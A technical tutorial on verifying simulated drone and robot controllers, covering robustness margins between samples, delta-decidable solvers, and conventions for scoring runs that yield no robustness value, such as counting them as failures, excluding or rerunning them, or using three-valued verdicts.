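A simulator records the drone's position at intervals, but the drone could pass too close to the mast between two records. A margin can account for this if the drone has a known top speed.

Let $L$ be the top speed and $h$ the time between records. Every moment is within $h/2$ of a record, either before or after it. In that time the drone can travel at most $Lh/2$, so its distance from a fixed obstacle can be at most $Lh/2$ less than at the nearer record. For an "always" requirement such as the clearance from the mast:

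$$\rho_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \rho_{\text{recorded}} - \frac{Lh}{2}$$

Suppose the drone's top speed is 1 m/s and the lowest recorded value is 0.3 m.

| Time between records | Possible loss, Lh/2 | Lowest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 m | −0.2 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.05 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.002 s | 0.001 m | 0.299 m |

The table of the landing with one record per second therefore does not prove that the drone stayed clear. The engineer can improve the bound a little by using both neighbouring records. If the values are $a$ and $b$ and the drone dips to $m$ in between, it must travel at least $a - m$ towards the mast and $b - m$ away from it. The total cannot exceed $Lh$, so:

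$$m \;\ge\; \frac{a + b - Lh}{2}$$

The values recorded at seconds 2 and 3 were 0.4 and 0.3 m, so the lowest possible value between those times is (0.4 + 0.3 − 1)/2 = −0.15 m. That is better than −0.2 m but still negative, so she needs more frequent records.

Margins for separate errors add up. If she wants a 0.2 m margin for simulator inaccuracies and records every 0.1 seconds, the lowest recorded value should be at least 0.25 m. If the obstacle also moves, she must add its top speed to the drone's. For a simple "eventually" requirement, she need not subtract anything for the gaps between recordings, because the drone's closest recorded approach to the pad cannot be closer than its true closest approach.

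Fainekos and Pappas prove a more general result for requirements with deadlines and nested operators. They subtract the full $Lh$ and slightly tighten the requirement by adjusting each time window by one sampling interval at both ends. In one example, they sample the signal sin t + sin 2t every 0.2 time units. Whenever the signal reaches 1.5, it must fall to −1 or lower between π and 2π time units later. The signal never changes faster than 3 per time unit, so $Lh$ is 0.6. The robustness value computed from the samples is about 0.74, which is above 0.6, so the continuous signal satisfies the requirement. A value of 0.5 would have been inconclusive without more frequent samples.

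A second example adds noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. Two neighbouring values can then differ by an extra 0.2 however close together they are recorded, so recording more often cannot reduce the possible loss below 0.2.

### Delta-decidability

An engineer may want to prove that ρ is high enough for every initial state in some region. No algorithm can do this for every system. Models of drones contain sines and cosines because drones rotate, and no algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that combines addition, multiplication and the sine function.

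Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, show that the problem becomes solvable if every variable has a bounded range and the solver may be imprecise near the boundary. The user chooses a small positive number δ. For a safety requirement, the algorithm gives one of two answers:

- "Safe" means that the requirement holds.
- "Possibly unsafe" means that a version of the requirement that is stricter by δ fails.

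(Their own labels are "True" and "δ-False".) A system that satisfies the requirement by less than δ fits both descriptions, so the algorithm may give either answer.

Gao and colleagues' proof turns the whole statement into a single number the way ρ does, by replacing "for all" with a minimum and "there exists" with a maximum. For the drone, this number is the lowest robustness value over all initial states in the region. An algorithm generally cannot tell whether such a number is exactly zero, but it can compute the number to any desired precision. It therefore computes the number to within δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2.

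If δ = 4 cm, the algorithm computes the lowest robustness value to within 1 cm. It answers "safe" if the computed value is at least 2 cm and "possibly unsafe" otherwise. A "safe" answer is correct because the true value must be at least 1 cm. A "possibly unsafe" answer is correct because the true value must be less than 3 cm, so a requirement stricter by 4 cm would fail. If the true value is 1.5 cm, the computed value may be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 cm, so the algorithm may give either answer.

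Only the "possibly unsafe" answer is ambiguous, because it covers both systems that break the requirement and systems that satisfy it by less than δ. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, argue that this ambiguity matters little when δ is small, because engineers should hardly regard a system as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This is reasonable for physical systems, but an engineer should not report a "possibly unsafe" answer as a discovered crash. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), the solver dReal implements the theory and produces proofs that other software can check.

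The engineer chooses ε to cover errors in the model or the records, whereas δ is the imprecision she allows the solver. She can use both by asking whether ρ is at least 0.2 m for every initial state, with δ set to 0.01 m. An answer of "safe" then proves the full 0.2 m margin. "Possibly unsafe" means that at least one initial state has a ρ below 0.21 m. Gao and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for models with differential equations, so even with a suitable δ, a practical solver can run out of time without an answer.

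### Runs without a value

All these guarantees need a bound on some error. A margin works when the engineer has a computed ρ and knows that the true value is at most ε below it. A run without a robustness value may lack a computed ρ, a bound on the error, or both.

Sometimes she can supply the bound. Suppose the recorder drops out for 0.3 seconds, and the drone's clearance beyond the required 0.5 m is 0.5 m just before the gap and 0.4 m just after it. With a top speed of 1 m/s, the lowest possible value during the gap is (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3 m, which meets her margin. A run that stops slightly early may also be usable. If the record of a 4-second landing ends at 3.9 seconds with a value of 0.6 m, the value cannot fall below 0.5 m in the last 0.1 seconds. If the lowest value earlier in the flight was 0.3 m, the missing records cannot change ρ.

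In the landing that diverged just after second 2, however, the drone could easily have reached the mast. The last trustworthy value was 0.4 m, and the drone had 2 seconds left, enough to travel 2 m. The speed limit may also be unreliable if the engineer took it from ordinary landings, because the controller may have been giving extreme commands when the solver failed.

The distance between trajectories explains why a larger ε does not help. Fainekos and Pappas allow this distance to be infinite. If the record puts the drone at infinity for even one moment, the record is infinitely far from every flight a real drone could make. A script may still compute a ρ of 0.4 m from that record, and every trajectory within 0.4 m of the record does stay clear of the mast. But the guarantee covers no real flight, because none is within 0.4 m of the record. If the record contains NaN, the distance is undefined.

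An automatic reset produces finite numbers, but the error can still be far larger than the margin. In the earlier example, the reset moved the drone from 0.9 m to 3 m from the mast between two records a second apart, which is farther than it could fly at its top speed of 1 m/s. Checking each pair of neighbouring records against that speed would catch the jump.

Input robustness has the same limitation. Finkbeiner and colleagues bound the size of the input error and leave for later work a model in which a few readings may be wrong by any amount. Their example program for an artificial pancreas shows how a substitute value can hide a fault. It replaces glucose readings outside the range from 10 to 300 with the previous reading, or with 90 if there is none. The alarms respond only to values above 120 or below 60, so an out-of-range first reading becomes 90 and sets off no alarm.

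Tolerance and delta-decidability also depend on values that may not exist. If a 10 per cent stronger wind makes the simulator diverge, the inner search has no ρ to compare, so the engineer does not know whether the controller tolerates that wind. Gao and colleagues require every function in the formula to be defined throughout the region. Time to collision is undefined when the closing speed is zero, so it fails this requirement if the region includes that speed.

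Raising ε from 0.2 m to 2 m would therefore not make the diverged landing measurable, and it would reject many landings that do have a robustness value. The engineer can still record the diverged landing as a failure, but that is a rule for scoring missing values and needs its own justification.

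## Counting unmeasurable behaviours as failures

Under the failure-counting convention, the engineer scores a run without a usable robustness value just as she would score a crash. For $N$ runs, let $z_i$ be 1 if run $i$ counts as a failure and 0 if it counts as safe:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \rho_i \text{ is usable and } \rho_i \ge \varepsilon \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

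"Otherwise" covers both a value below the margin and a missing value. $N$ is the number of runs she started, including any that did not finish. The earlier script that counted only landings with ρ ≥ 0.2 as safe already follows this rule.

### A published case

Benton and colleagues build the rule into the robustness value itself. Each skill in their behaviour graph has a certificate, which checks that the skill left the robot where it should. After the navigation skill, the agent must be in the intended cell of the grid. After the mapping skill, its labels for the neighbouring cells must match the real ones. A certificate $C$ is worth 1 if the check succeeds and −1 if it fails. The whole behaviour $B$ then gets the value

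$$\rho_B = \begin{cases} \min_{\gamma} C(\gamma) & \text{if the behaviour finished} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where γ runs through the skills that the robot used. The value is 1 only if the behaviour finished and every skill did its job. A runtime error gets the same −1 as a robot that ends up in the wrong cell.

In the simulated test, the agent had to search the grid for a goal and then travel between the goal and its starting cell five times. It succeeded from all 100 randomly drawn starts. Using the sampling theorem for the lowest of $N$ values, Benton and colleagues conclude with 99.4 per cent confidence that it would succeed from at least 95 per cent of the possible starts. They then ran it from 2,000 more starts, and it succeeded every time. If the true success rate had been below 95 per cent, the chance of 2,000 successes in a row would have been less than 1 in 10⁴⁴.

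In the hardware test, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist scooped sand from one container into another. Before each scoop, the experimenters placed the containers by hand at a random distance from a set point. The arm succeeded in all 59 trials, the minimum needed to support a success rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Since every reported run succeeded, the −1 for unfinished behaviours never affected a result. It would have mattered if one of the 100 simulated runs had stopped with a runtime error. If Benton and colleagues had discarded that run, they would have had 99 successes in 99 runs, and their confidence would still have rounded to 99.4 per cent. Scoring it as −1 would have made −1 the lowest value, and the theorem would then have shown only that future values will probably be at least −1, which is true of any behaviour, even one that always fails.

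Benton and colleagues count runtime failures but exclude inadmissible starts. In the grid, a start is admissible if the agent can reach at least one goal. Excluding other starts is reasonable because no controller could succeed if obstacles enclosed every goal, and the claim covers only admissible starts. The general definition is riskier because it calls a start admissible if the behaviour's own start function accepts it, so a behaviour that declined difficult starts would face an easier test. The grid avoids this problem because admissibility there depends only on the map. In the scooping test, nobody could work out beforehand which camera positions would keep both containers in view, so a badly chosen position would have shown up as failed trials.

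*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) applies the same convention to three neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulated navigation task that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour. A run failed if it incurred a cost, if the environment stopped early or if a step produced a non-finite number. A run that reached the limit of 500 steps without a cost counted as a success, because the requirement was only to avoid costs until the first goal or the step limit. In each of the six tests, between 98 and 133 of the 256 runs succeeded this way. Scoring them as failures would instead have tested whether the controller reaches the goal.

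The safe runs and the runs with a cost add up to 256 in every test, so no run was counted as a failure only because a value was missing. Neither paper therefore shows how the convention affects results when values are missing.

### Why the count is an upper bound

The argument for the convention has three premises. First, the claim is an upper bound on failures, for example "at most 50 of these 1,000 landings missed the margin". Second, each unmeasured run was in truth either safe or unsafe. Third, scoring all of them as unsafe can only raise the count. If $F$ runs are known failures, $U$ runs have no value and $u$ of those $U$ would have failed, then $u$ lies between 0 and $U$, so:

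$$F \;\le\; F + u \;\le\; F + U$$

The engineer does not know $u$ and does not need to. Her 1,000 landings give these counts:

| | Known failures | Without a value | Counted failures | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the margin | 5 | 25 | 30 | 0.5 to 3 per cent |
| With the margin | 25 | 25 | 50 | 2.5 to 5 per cent |

If her client tolerates 3 per cent, the controller only just passes without the margin and fails with it. These rates describe the sample, so a claim about future landings also has to allow for chance. The convention overstates the sample's failure rate by at most $U/N$, here 2.5 percentage points, and she can report that limit to the client.

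The bound holds even if the second premise fails for a diverged landing. If the controller issued commands for which the model was never valid, there may be no fact about how that landing would have ended. The convention counts such a run as one failure, although it adds none to the true number of failures.

The third premise needs more care because it assumes that every run scored as safe really was safe. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this assumption can fail. The paper studies RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, some of which involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. In one episode, the controller LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, though no part of the robot is touching it, and it flies out of the basket.

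Zhou and colleagues call such a jump a contact artifact. On five container tasks, they found artifacts in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures, but also in 19 of its successes, because a can that flies up may fall back into the basket. They replayed the 19 successes with a limit on how fast the simulator could push the object away, and 10 became failures.

The benchmark's reported success rate of 83.1 per cent is not conservative, because an ejection counted as a failure only when the object ended up in the wrong place. Counting every episode with untrustworthy physics as a failure, including those that appear to succeed, gives 75.8 per cent. This figure is a lower bound on the success rate only if the detector found every artifact that could change an outcome.

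### Missing values inside a requirement

The argument above concerns the verdict on a whole run, and it fails if a script applies the same rule to parts of a requirement. Suppose the drone must recover its distance from the mast whenever the wind exceeds 8 m/s. If the wind sensor drops out and the script scores "the wind exceeds 8 m/s" as false, the requirement counts as met at that moment whether or not the drone recovered.

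The same happens with numerical scores, because the calculation reverses the sign of the "if" part. A penalty of −1 for the missing wind reading therefore becomes +1. If the drone fell short of recovery by 0.1 m, the requirement's score is the larger of +1 and −0.1, so the requirement counts as met despite the failed recovery.

The simplest repair is to apply the failure rule to the requirement as a whole. If a script cannot compute ρ for a run because a reading is missing, the run counts as a failure, and no negation within the requirement can turn that into a pass. This can discard useful evidence, though, because the missing reading may not affect whether the run meets the requirement.

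Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give a method that keeps more of the evidence. They wrote it for runs still in progress, where the unseen values lie in the future, but the same arithmetic works for a gap in the middle of a record. Each unseen quantity gets an interval from its lowest to its highest possible value. Negation reverses the signs and swaps the two ends, while minima and maxima apply to each end separately. If the wind can be anything from 0 to 40 m/s, the calculation at the moment of the gap is:

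| Statement | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| The wind exceeds 8 m/s | −8 | 32 |
| The wind does not exceed 8 m/s | −32 | 8 |
| The drone recovers | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| If the wind exceeds 8 m/s, the drone recovers | −0.1 | 8 |

The engineer uses the lower end of the last row, so the run fails. If the drone had recovered with 0.3 m to spare, the lower end would have been 0.3 m, and this moment would have met her margin regardless of the wind.

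*Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (2018) describes a related repair for requirements that can only be true or false. It first rewrites the formula so that negation applies only to the basic statements, then represents the opposite of each one as a separate statement. When the wind reading is missing, a pessimistic check can then treat both "the wind exceeds 8 m/s" and "the wind does not exceed 8 m/s" as false, so the drone must recover to pass.

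Both methods can err on the side of caution. Every run satisfies the requirement that the wind either exceeds 8 m/s or does not, but a run with a missing reading fails the pessimistic check, and the interval method gives it a lower bound of −8.

A requirement can also depend on an event not happening without containing an obvious "not". *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of robots whose messages may get lost on the way to a central monitor. If the monitor assumes that unreported events did not happen, a lost message can hide a violation such as several robots together exceeding a limit, so the assumption is unsafe. The same assumption is conservative when the violation is that no robot observed a certain sector, because a lost message can then cause a false alarm.

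### Penalties that enter an average

When the engineer only counts failures, any penalty below the margin has the same effect, whether it is −1 or −1,000. The size of the penalty matters once she averages the values.

The worst possible score for Benton and colleagues is −1, because their certificates take only the values 1 and −1. On other scales, −1 may be too mild. Suppose the drone starts 2.6 m from the centre of the pad and must at some moment come within 0.6 m of the centre. The value is 0.6 m minus the drone's closest distance to the centre, which cannot exceed its starting distance, so the worst possible value is 0.6 − 2.6 = −2 m.

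Suppose the 975 measured landings average 0.4 m on this requirement and the client wants an overall average of at least 0.35 m. Scoring each of the 25 missing values as −1 gives an average of (975 × 0.4 − 25)/1,000 = 0.365 m, so the controller passes, but scoring each as −2 gives 0.34 m, so it fails. A controller that never got any closer to the pad in those 25 landings would average 0.34 m, so 0.365 m is not a safe lower bound.

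The solution is to assign the worst value that the requirement can produce. For the distance from the mast, this is −0.5 m, because a distance cannot be negative, so a penalty of −1 would be harsher than necessary. For quantities with no natural limit, such as speed, the worst value is −∞, and one missing run makes the whole average −∞. Some measures of risk have the same problem. In these cases, the engineer can report the number of failures instead, or set a limit on the scale before she sees any results.

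A minimum has the same weakness. If −1 replaces a true value of −2, the engineer may report −1 as the worst result in her sample when it was not.

### Claims that extra failures can flatter

The first premise was that the claim is an upper bound on failures. Other safety claims have failures in the denominator.

Suppose the engineer also wants to claim that a monitor, which raises an alarm during bad landings, detects 95 per cent of failures. It detected 23 of the 25 measured landings that missed the margin, or 92 per cent. Suppose also that all 25 landings without a value diverged, and that the monitor raised an alarm each time because it always does so when the position is invalid. If she counts these landings as failures, the monitor has detected 48 of 50, or 96 per cent. The claim now appears to hold, although the monitor is no better at detecting a drone that flies too close to the mast.

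*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a percentage depends on the mix of failures. A vision-language model judged from a camera image whether a robot arm had placed a cube in a tray. In some failures, the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor. In a separate test of such failures, the model wrongly accepted 148 of the 160 in which the bottom of the cube was below the tray's rim, which can hide the gap under the cube from the camera, and none of the 160 in which it was above the rim.

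Training the arm raised its success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 per cent and removed most of the failures that were easy to see. The judge did not change. The failures of this type that it accepted fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts, but the share of such failures that it accepted rose from 31.1 to 50.0 per cent. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of all attempts and the share of failures. The landing monitor missed 2 failures in 1,000 landings whether or not the diverged landings count as failures, so reporting that number would have shown that the 96 per cent was too favourable.

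The solution is to state the claim first and then give each missing run the verdict that makes the claim hardest to support. For the monitor, a diverged landing with an alarm should be left out of the calculation, because including it could only raise the percentage of failures detected. A diverged landing without an alarm should count as a missed failure. The result is then 92 per cent if all 25 diverged landings had alarms, and 46 per cent (23 of 50) if none did.

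A claim that a controller is bad needs the same care. The engineer may want to argue for replacing it because it misses the margin in at least 4 per cent of these landings. Only 25 of her 50 counted failures are known failures, so she can show a failure rate of only 2.5 per cent, not the 5 per cent that the full count implies.

### Hidden causes

The engineer can record the cause of each failure beside its score. If she reports only the total, a developer who reads "50 failures" cannot tell that half of those landings produced no value, and may spend weeks retraining a network when the fault is in the time step.

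Existing test systems store such labels. *γ-Scape* (2026), a simulated world for testing mobile robots, lists failures of the physics or the evaluator separately from valid failures of the controller, and has another category for lost connections to the model. Tian and colleagues distinguish a safety failure from a failure to complete the task, and both from a run in which the planned challenge never occurred. With records like these, the engineer can still report 50 counted failures to the client and tell the developer which 25 landings need a different kind of investigation.

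The labels also let readers recalculate the result. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which tests software agents rather than robots, planned 1,944 runs and could not determine the outcome of 65. Infrastructure interruptions caused 61 of these, and the other 4 finished with ambiguous results. The main results still include every planned run, so a reader can see how much the missing outcomes could change a score.

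### Faults in the simulator

The convention can also count equipment faults against a controller. RoboTwin supplies a scripted demonstration for each task, which is given the exact positions of the objects. The demonstration for the can task failed from 22 starts, and Zhou and colleagues found that the simulator had ejected the can in 16 of them. When they limited the ejection speed, the demonstration succeeded in 13 of those 16.

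RoboTwin tests a controller only from starts where the demonstration succeeds. That check does not depend on the controller, but here the simulator's faults affected which starts were admissible.

Counting unmeasurable behaviours as failures gives an upper bound on the controller's failures, which remains valid even if the simulator caused some of them. The bound may be loose, but it does not mislead a client who wants to know the worst case. It is less useful for comparing controllers. If every episode with an artifact counts as a failure, LingBot-VA's success rate on the five container tasks is 75.8 per cent, and that of a second controller, HyVLA, is 86.0 per cent. Both figures are lower bounds on success, so the difference between them is weak evidence of which controller is better.

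Zhou and colleagues then traced the artifact to a fixed threshold in the physics engine's collision detection, which made the engine report an overlap of about 2 cm between objects that were not touching. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes and HyVLA in 94, a gap small enough to be chance. So when a fault is common, the engineer should repair the simulator and run new tests. Until then, she can keep the conservative figure as a bound and avoid ranking controllers by it.

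When faults are rare, counting them as failures rather than excluding them hardly changes the result. In *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a human operator took over simulated robot arms shortly after a learned controller had begun to fail. Of 2,799 attempts, 15 ended in physics faults. *FailPoint-X* excludes these and reports that the operator succeeded 88.8 per cent of the time. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 88.3 per cent.

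### Controllers that can never pass

Suppose the client tolerates a failure rate of 1 per cent. If 25 of every 1,000 landings cannot be measured, the counted failure rate cannot fall below 2.5 per cent, even for a perfect controller. Simulating more landings would not help, because the same share would be unmeasurable. A useful controller could therefore remain unverifiable because of its simulator.

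For a claim made before deployment, this outcome is correct. The engineer's records are compatible with 25 failures in 1,000 landings, so they do not support a claim of 1 per cent. She has to reduce the number of missing values, and some may be easy to recover. If 10 of the 25 landings had only short gaps in the recording, and the drone's top speed means it must have stayed at least 0.7 m from the mast throughout, those 10 count as safe and the count with the margin falls from 50 to 40.

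The objection is stronger for a monitor that must give verdicts while the robots are operating, because a false alarm can also do harm. A drone that abandons its landing whenever a message is late may run out of battery. Kekatos and colleagues therefore call a monitor sound only if it never reports that all is well when a violation has happened, and never reports a violation that did not happen. They prove that if a violation can depend on messages from at least two robots, and an adversary can block messages, no sound monitor can give a definite verdict by every deadline.

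The proof compares two situations. In the first, a robot sends the message that would complete the evidence of a violation, and the adversary blocks it. In the second, the event never happens and the robot sends nothing. The monitor receives the same messages in both, so it must give the same verdict. "No violation" is wrong in the first situation and "violation" is wrong in the second. A monitor that counts every gap in the evidence as a failure avoids the first error but makes the second. To avoid both, it needs a third verdict, "unknown".

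## Excluding, rerunning or reporting unmeasurable behaviours separately

With "unknown" as a third verdict, the engineer has 970 landings that met the requirement, 5 that broke it and 25 unknowns. Her client still wants a failure rate. Counting the unknowns as failures gives 3 per cent, which is a valid upper limit but may be six times the true rate. She could instead exclude the 25 landings, rerun them or report them separately.

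### Exclusion

The exclusion convention removes the 25 landings from both the failures and the total. The failure rate is then 5 in 975, or 0.51 per cent.

Excluding unmeasurable behaviours is sometimes right. Suppose the engineer had divided her landings at random among 40 computers, 25 to each, and one computer never started because of a faulty power supply. The missing landings are a random sample of all the landings, so she has no reason to expect more failures among them than among the rest. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. Counting these landings as failures would add 2.5 percentage points to the controller's failure rate, even though the controller didn't cause the fault. Excluding them only makes her sample slightly smaller.

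To see what happens in other cases, let $u$ be the share of landings without a value, $p_m$ the failure rate among the measured landings and $q$ the unknown failure rate among the others. The failure rate $p$ of the whole batch is

$$p = (1-u)\,p_m + u\,q$$

Exclusion reports $p_m$. Its error is the difference between the two:

$$p - p_m = u\,(q - p_m)$$

If any landings are missing, the error is zero only when $q = p_m$, which means that the missing landings fail exactly as often as the measured ones. In the running example, $u$ is 2.5 per cent and $p_m$ is 0.51 per cent:

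| Failures among the 25 | True failure rate | Rate after exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 per cent | 0.51 per cent |
| 1 | 0.6 per cent | 0.51 per cent |
| 5 | 1.0 per cent | 0.51 per cent |
| 25 | 3.0 per cent | 0.51 per cent |

Excluding the missing runs can overstate the failure rate by at most about 0.01 percentage points, but can understate it by almost 2.5. A single failure among the 25 missing runs is enough to make the reported rate too low. When failures are rare, exclusion gives nearly the same result as assuming that all the missing runs were safe.

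Even an ordinary equipment fault can bias which landings go unmeasured. Suppose the computer had started normally but lost power halfway through its work. A landing that takes 40 seconds to compute is twice as likely to be in progress at that moment as one that takes 20 seconds. If contact with the mast slows the simulator, the power cut is more likely to interrupt a landing in which the drone touched the mast.

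The engineer can look for such patterns by comparing what she knows about the missing and measured landings, such as their starting positions and weather. She may also be able to correct for a difference. Suppose that in another batch of 1,000 landings, 100 are in gusty weather and 900 in calm. One in five gusty landings breaks the requirement and no calm landing does, so the true failure rate is 2 per cent. The gust model often crashes, whatever the drone does, and half of the gusty landings lose their values. That leaves 50 gusty landings, 10 of them failures, and 900 calm ones. Excluding the missing landings gives a failure rate of 10 in 950, or 1.05 per cent.

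But she knows the weather in every landing, even the lost ones. Gusty landings make up 10 per cent of the batch, and 20 per cent of the measured ones fail, so the corrected rate is 2 per cent. This works because the crashes had nothing to do with how each gusty landing would have ended. If a landing has no measurement because the drone hit the mast, comparing starting conditions won't correct the error.

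The figure of 0.51 per cent is correct for measurable landings, but the client's drone will also encounter the conditions in which the simulator diverged.

### Rerunning

Repeating a lost run is better than excluding it if the repeat recovers the value the original run would have had. This is possible when the equipment failed and the engineer has saved the initial state and every random seed. Tian and colleagues repeated 1,600 of their robot-arm runs with the same settings and seeds, and all 1,600 matched the originals in safety-relevant behaviour. They also kept the list of planned tests fixed, so recovering from an infrastructure failure could not add or replace a test.

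If the simulator diverged, an exact rerun will normally diverge again. The engineer may then be tempted to change something, and the effect on the failure rate depends on what she changes.

She could draw new landings at random until she has 1,000 values. Each replacement comes from the measurable landings, which fail at the rate $p_m$. The expected result is the same as with exclusion, 0.51 per cent, but the report shows 1,000 landings with none missing. In the gusty batch, this method would replace most of the lost gusty landings with calm ones and leave the rate near 1.05 per cent.

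Alternatively, she could keep each lost landing's starting state and weather and redraw only the noise. Every replacement in the gusty batch would then be gusty, and the failure rate would return to 2 per cent on average.

Rerunning fails if the controller's own behaviour causes the missing value. Suppose each gusty landing still has a one-in-five chance of failure, but the simulator now diverges exactly when the drone breaks the requirement. All 20 failed landings lose their values. When the engineer repeats them with new gusts, about 16 finish safely. She repeats the others until they do too, and ends up with 1,000 safe landings and a measured failure rate of zero. The only remaining evidence of the failures is about 25 extra attempts in the log, if her software keeps one.

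Rerunning with new noise may also leave the outcome unchanged. Tian and colleagues repeated eight selected runs ten times each with a new random seed for the controller, and all 80 repeats reproduced the original safety-relevant behaviour. They chose the eight runs to cover different tasks and faults, so this result does not measure how often a typical run would repeat its behaviour.

Rerunning a landing does the most harm when its result can be measured. If the engineer suspects that every failure is a glitch, repeats the landing once with new noise and records only the second result, a controller that fails one landing in 20 will appear to fail one in 400.

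She can avoid these problems by deciding before the first landing which error messages justify a repeat and how many attempts she will allow. If an exact repeat finishes, that suggests an equipment fault stopped the original, and she can use the repeat's value. Rerunning a diverged landing with finer time steps may recover its value. A rerun with new noise is a different landing, so she should record it alongside the lost one instead of overwriting it.

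### A third verdict

A separate verdict avoids guessing how a run would have ended. The idea comes from runtime verification, in which a monitor observes a system as it operates and so has data on only the beginning of the system's behaviour. Much of this work uses linear temporal logic, which is related to signal temporal logic, but its basic statements are true or false rather than numerical.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) gives the monitor three possible verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the requirement, "false" if every possible continuation breaks it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

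*The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, by the same three researchers, describes a drawback. If a system must always stay safe and does so, the verdict stays inconclusive forever, because no finite observation rules out a later violation. The paper therefore divides "inconclusive" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". A requirement that something always holds is possibly true as long as nothing has broken it. A requirement that something eventually happens is possibly false until it happens.

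These labels do not predict outcomes, so a drone 0.9 m from the mast and closing gets the same "possibly true" as one flying away. The 4-second deadline removes the original problem for the landings, because every complete record gets a definite verdict.

### Weak, neutral and strong readings

Some test software accepts only "true" or "false", even for a run that ended early. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, describes three ways to choose between the two. Its examples come from hardware testing, where a simulation may stop before a circuit has finished responding.

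The weak reading counts anything the record leaves undecided as true. It suits a monitor that runs alongside somebody else's test, because an unfinished task may be "the fault of the test" for stopping too soon. The strong reading counts anything undecided as false, and suits a test that is supposed to continue until it confirms the correct output. The neutral reading treats the record as if it were the whole run, so an "always" requirement passes if nothing has broken it so far, and an "eventually" requirement fails if the event has not happened yet.

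A robustness interval keeps the numerical information by giving the lowest and highest values that ρ could still take. Deshmukh and colleagues compute these values, as in the earlier example of the missing wind measurement. The upper end corresponds to the weak reading and the lower end to the strong one. If the upper end is negative, the requirement is false even on the weak reading, and if the lower end is positive, it is true even on the strong reading.

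Consider again the landing that broke off after second 2. The drone had to stay at least 0.5 m from the mast for 4 seconds and come within 0.6 m of the pad's centre at some moment. Its records are:

| Second | Distance to mast (m) | Distance to pad centre (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

So far, the drone has stayed 0.4 m beyond the required distance from the mast, and it is 0.6 m short of the landing zone. It still has time to hit the mast, which would give the clearance requirement a value of −0.5 m. It also has time to reach the centre of the pad, which would give the landing requirement a value of 0.6 m.

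| Method | Stay clear of the mast | Reach the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Three verdicts | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Four verdicts | possibly true | possibly false |
| Weak reading | true | true |
| Neutral reading | true | false |
| Strong reading | false | false |
| Robustness interval | −0.5 to 0.4 m | −0.6 to 0.6 m |

A script that computes ρ from the available records gives the neutral values, 0.4 m and −0.6 m. So an engineer who has never chosen a convention will pass some truncated landings and fail others, depending on whether the requirement contains "always" or "eventually".

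The strong reading is a form of failure counting that handles negation correctly. To decide whether "not A" is true on the strong reading, Eisner and colleagues evaluate A on the weak reading and reverse the answer. If the drone must recover from gusts and the record ends before the wind is measured, the strong reading therefore does not accept the missing measurement as proof of calm weather, unlike the script that scored missing statements as false.

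Under the weak reading, a requirement and its opposite can both be true when the record is too short. A "true" result therefore means only that the record contains no proof of a violation, and the engineer should not count it as a measured success.

### When the missing part does not matter

All these methods agree once the record is enough to decide whether the requirement holds. For example, if the drone had been 0.4 m from the mast at second 1, the clearance requirement would be false on every reading, whatever happened later, and the landing requirement would likewise be true on every reading if the drone had reached the pad by second 2. Eisner and colleagues use the term "definitive prefix" for the shortest record on which the weak, neutral and strong readings agree. A landing that diverges after this point still has a trustworthy verdict, so the engineer can remove it from her list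 of unknowns.

Deshmukh and colleagues use the same idea to save time. Their monitor stops a simulation as soon as the robustness interval determines the verdict. In most of their experiments, this saved 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation time, while monitoring added less than 1 per cent. The engineer can include these shortened runs in a failure count, but cannot use them to find the worst robustness value in the batch because their exact ρ remains unknown.

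*Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) extends the logic of truncated runs to records with a gap in the middle rather than a missing end.

A robustness interval can also come from statistics. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that receive only camera images and must estimate distances from them. The method compares the estimates with the true values in calibration runs and subtracts an allowance for error, which gives a lower limit on ρ that holds with a chosen probability. This limit does not cover a broken camera if the cameras worked in every calibration run, because the method assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

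### Combining verdicts

A landing often has several requirements, and a monitor must combine their verdicts into one. TTCN-3, a standard language for testing communication systems, uses the rule that a verdict can only get worse: "inconclusive" replaces "pass", and "fail" replaces both. This is logically correct when the landing must meet every requirement. One proven violation means the landing fails, and if there are no violations but one requirement is inconclusive, the overall verdict is inconclusive.

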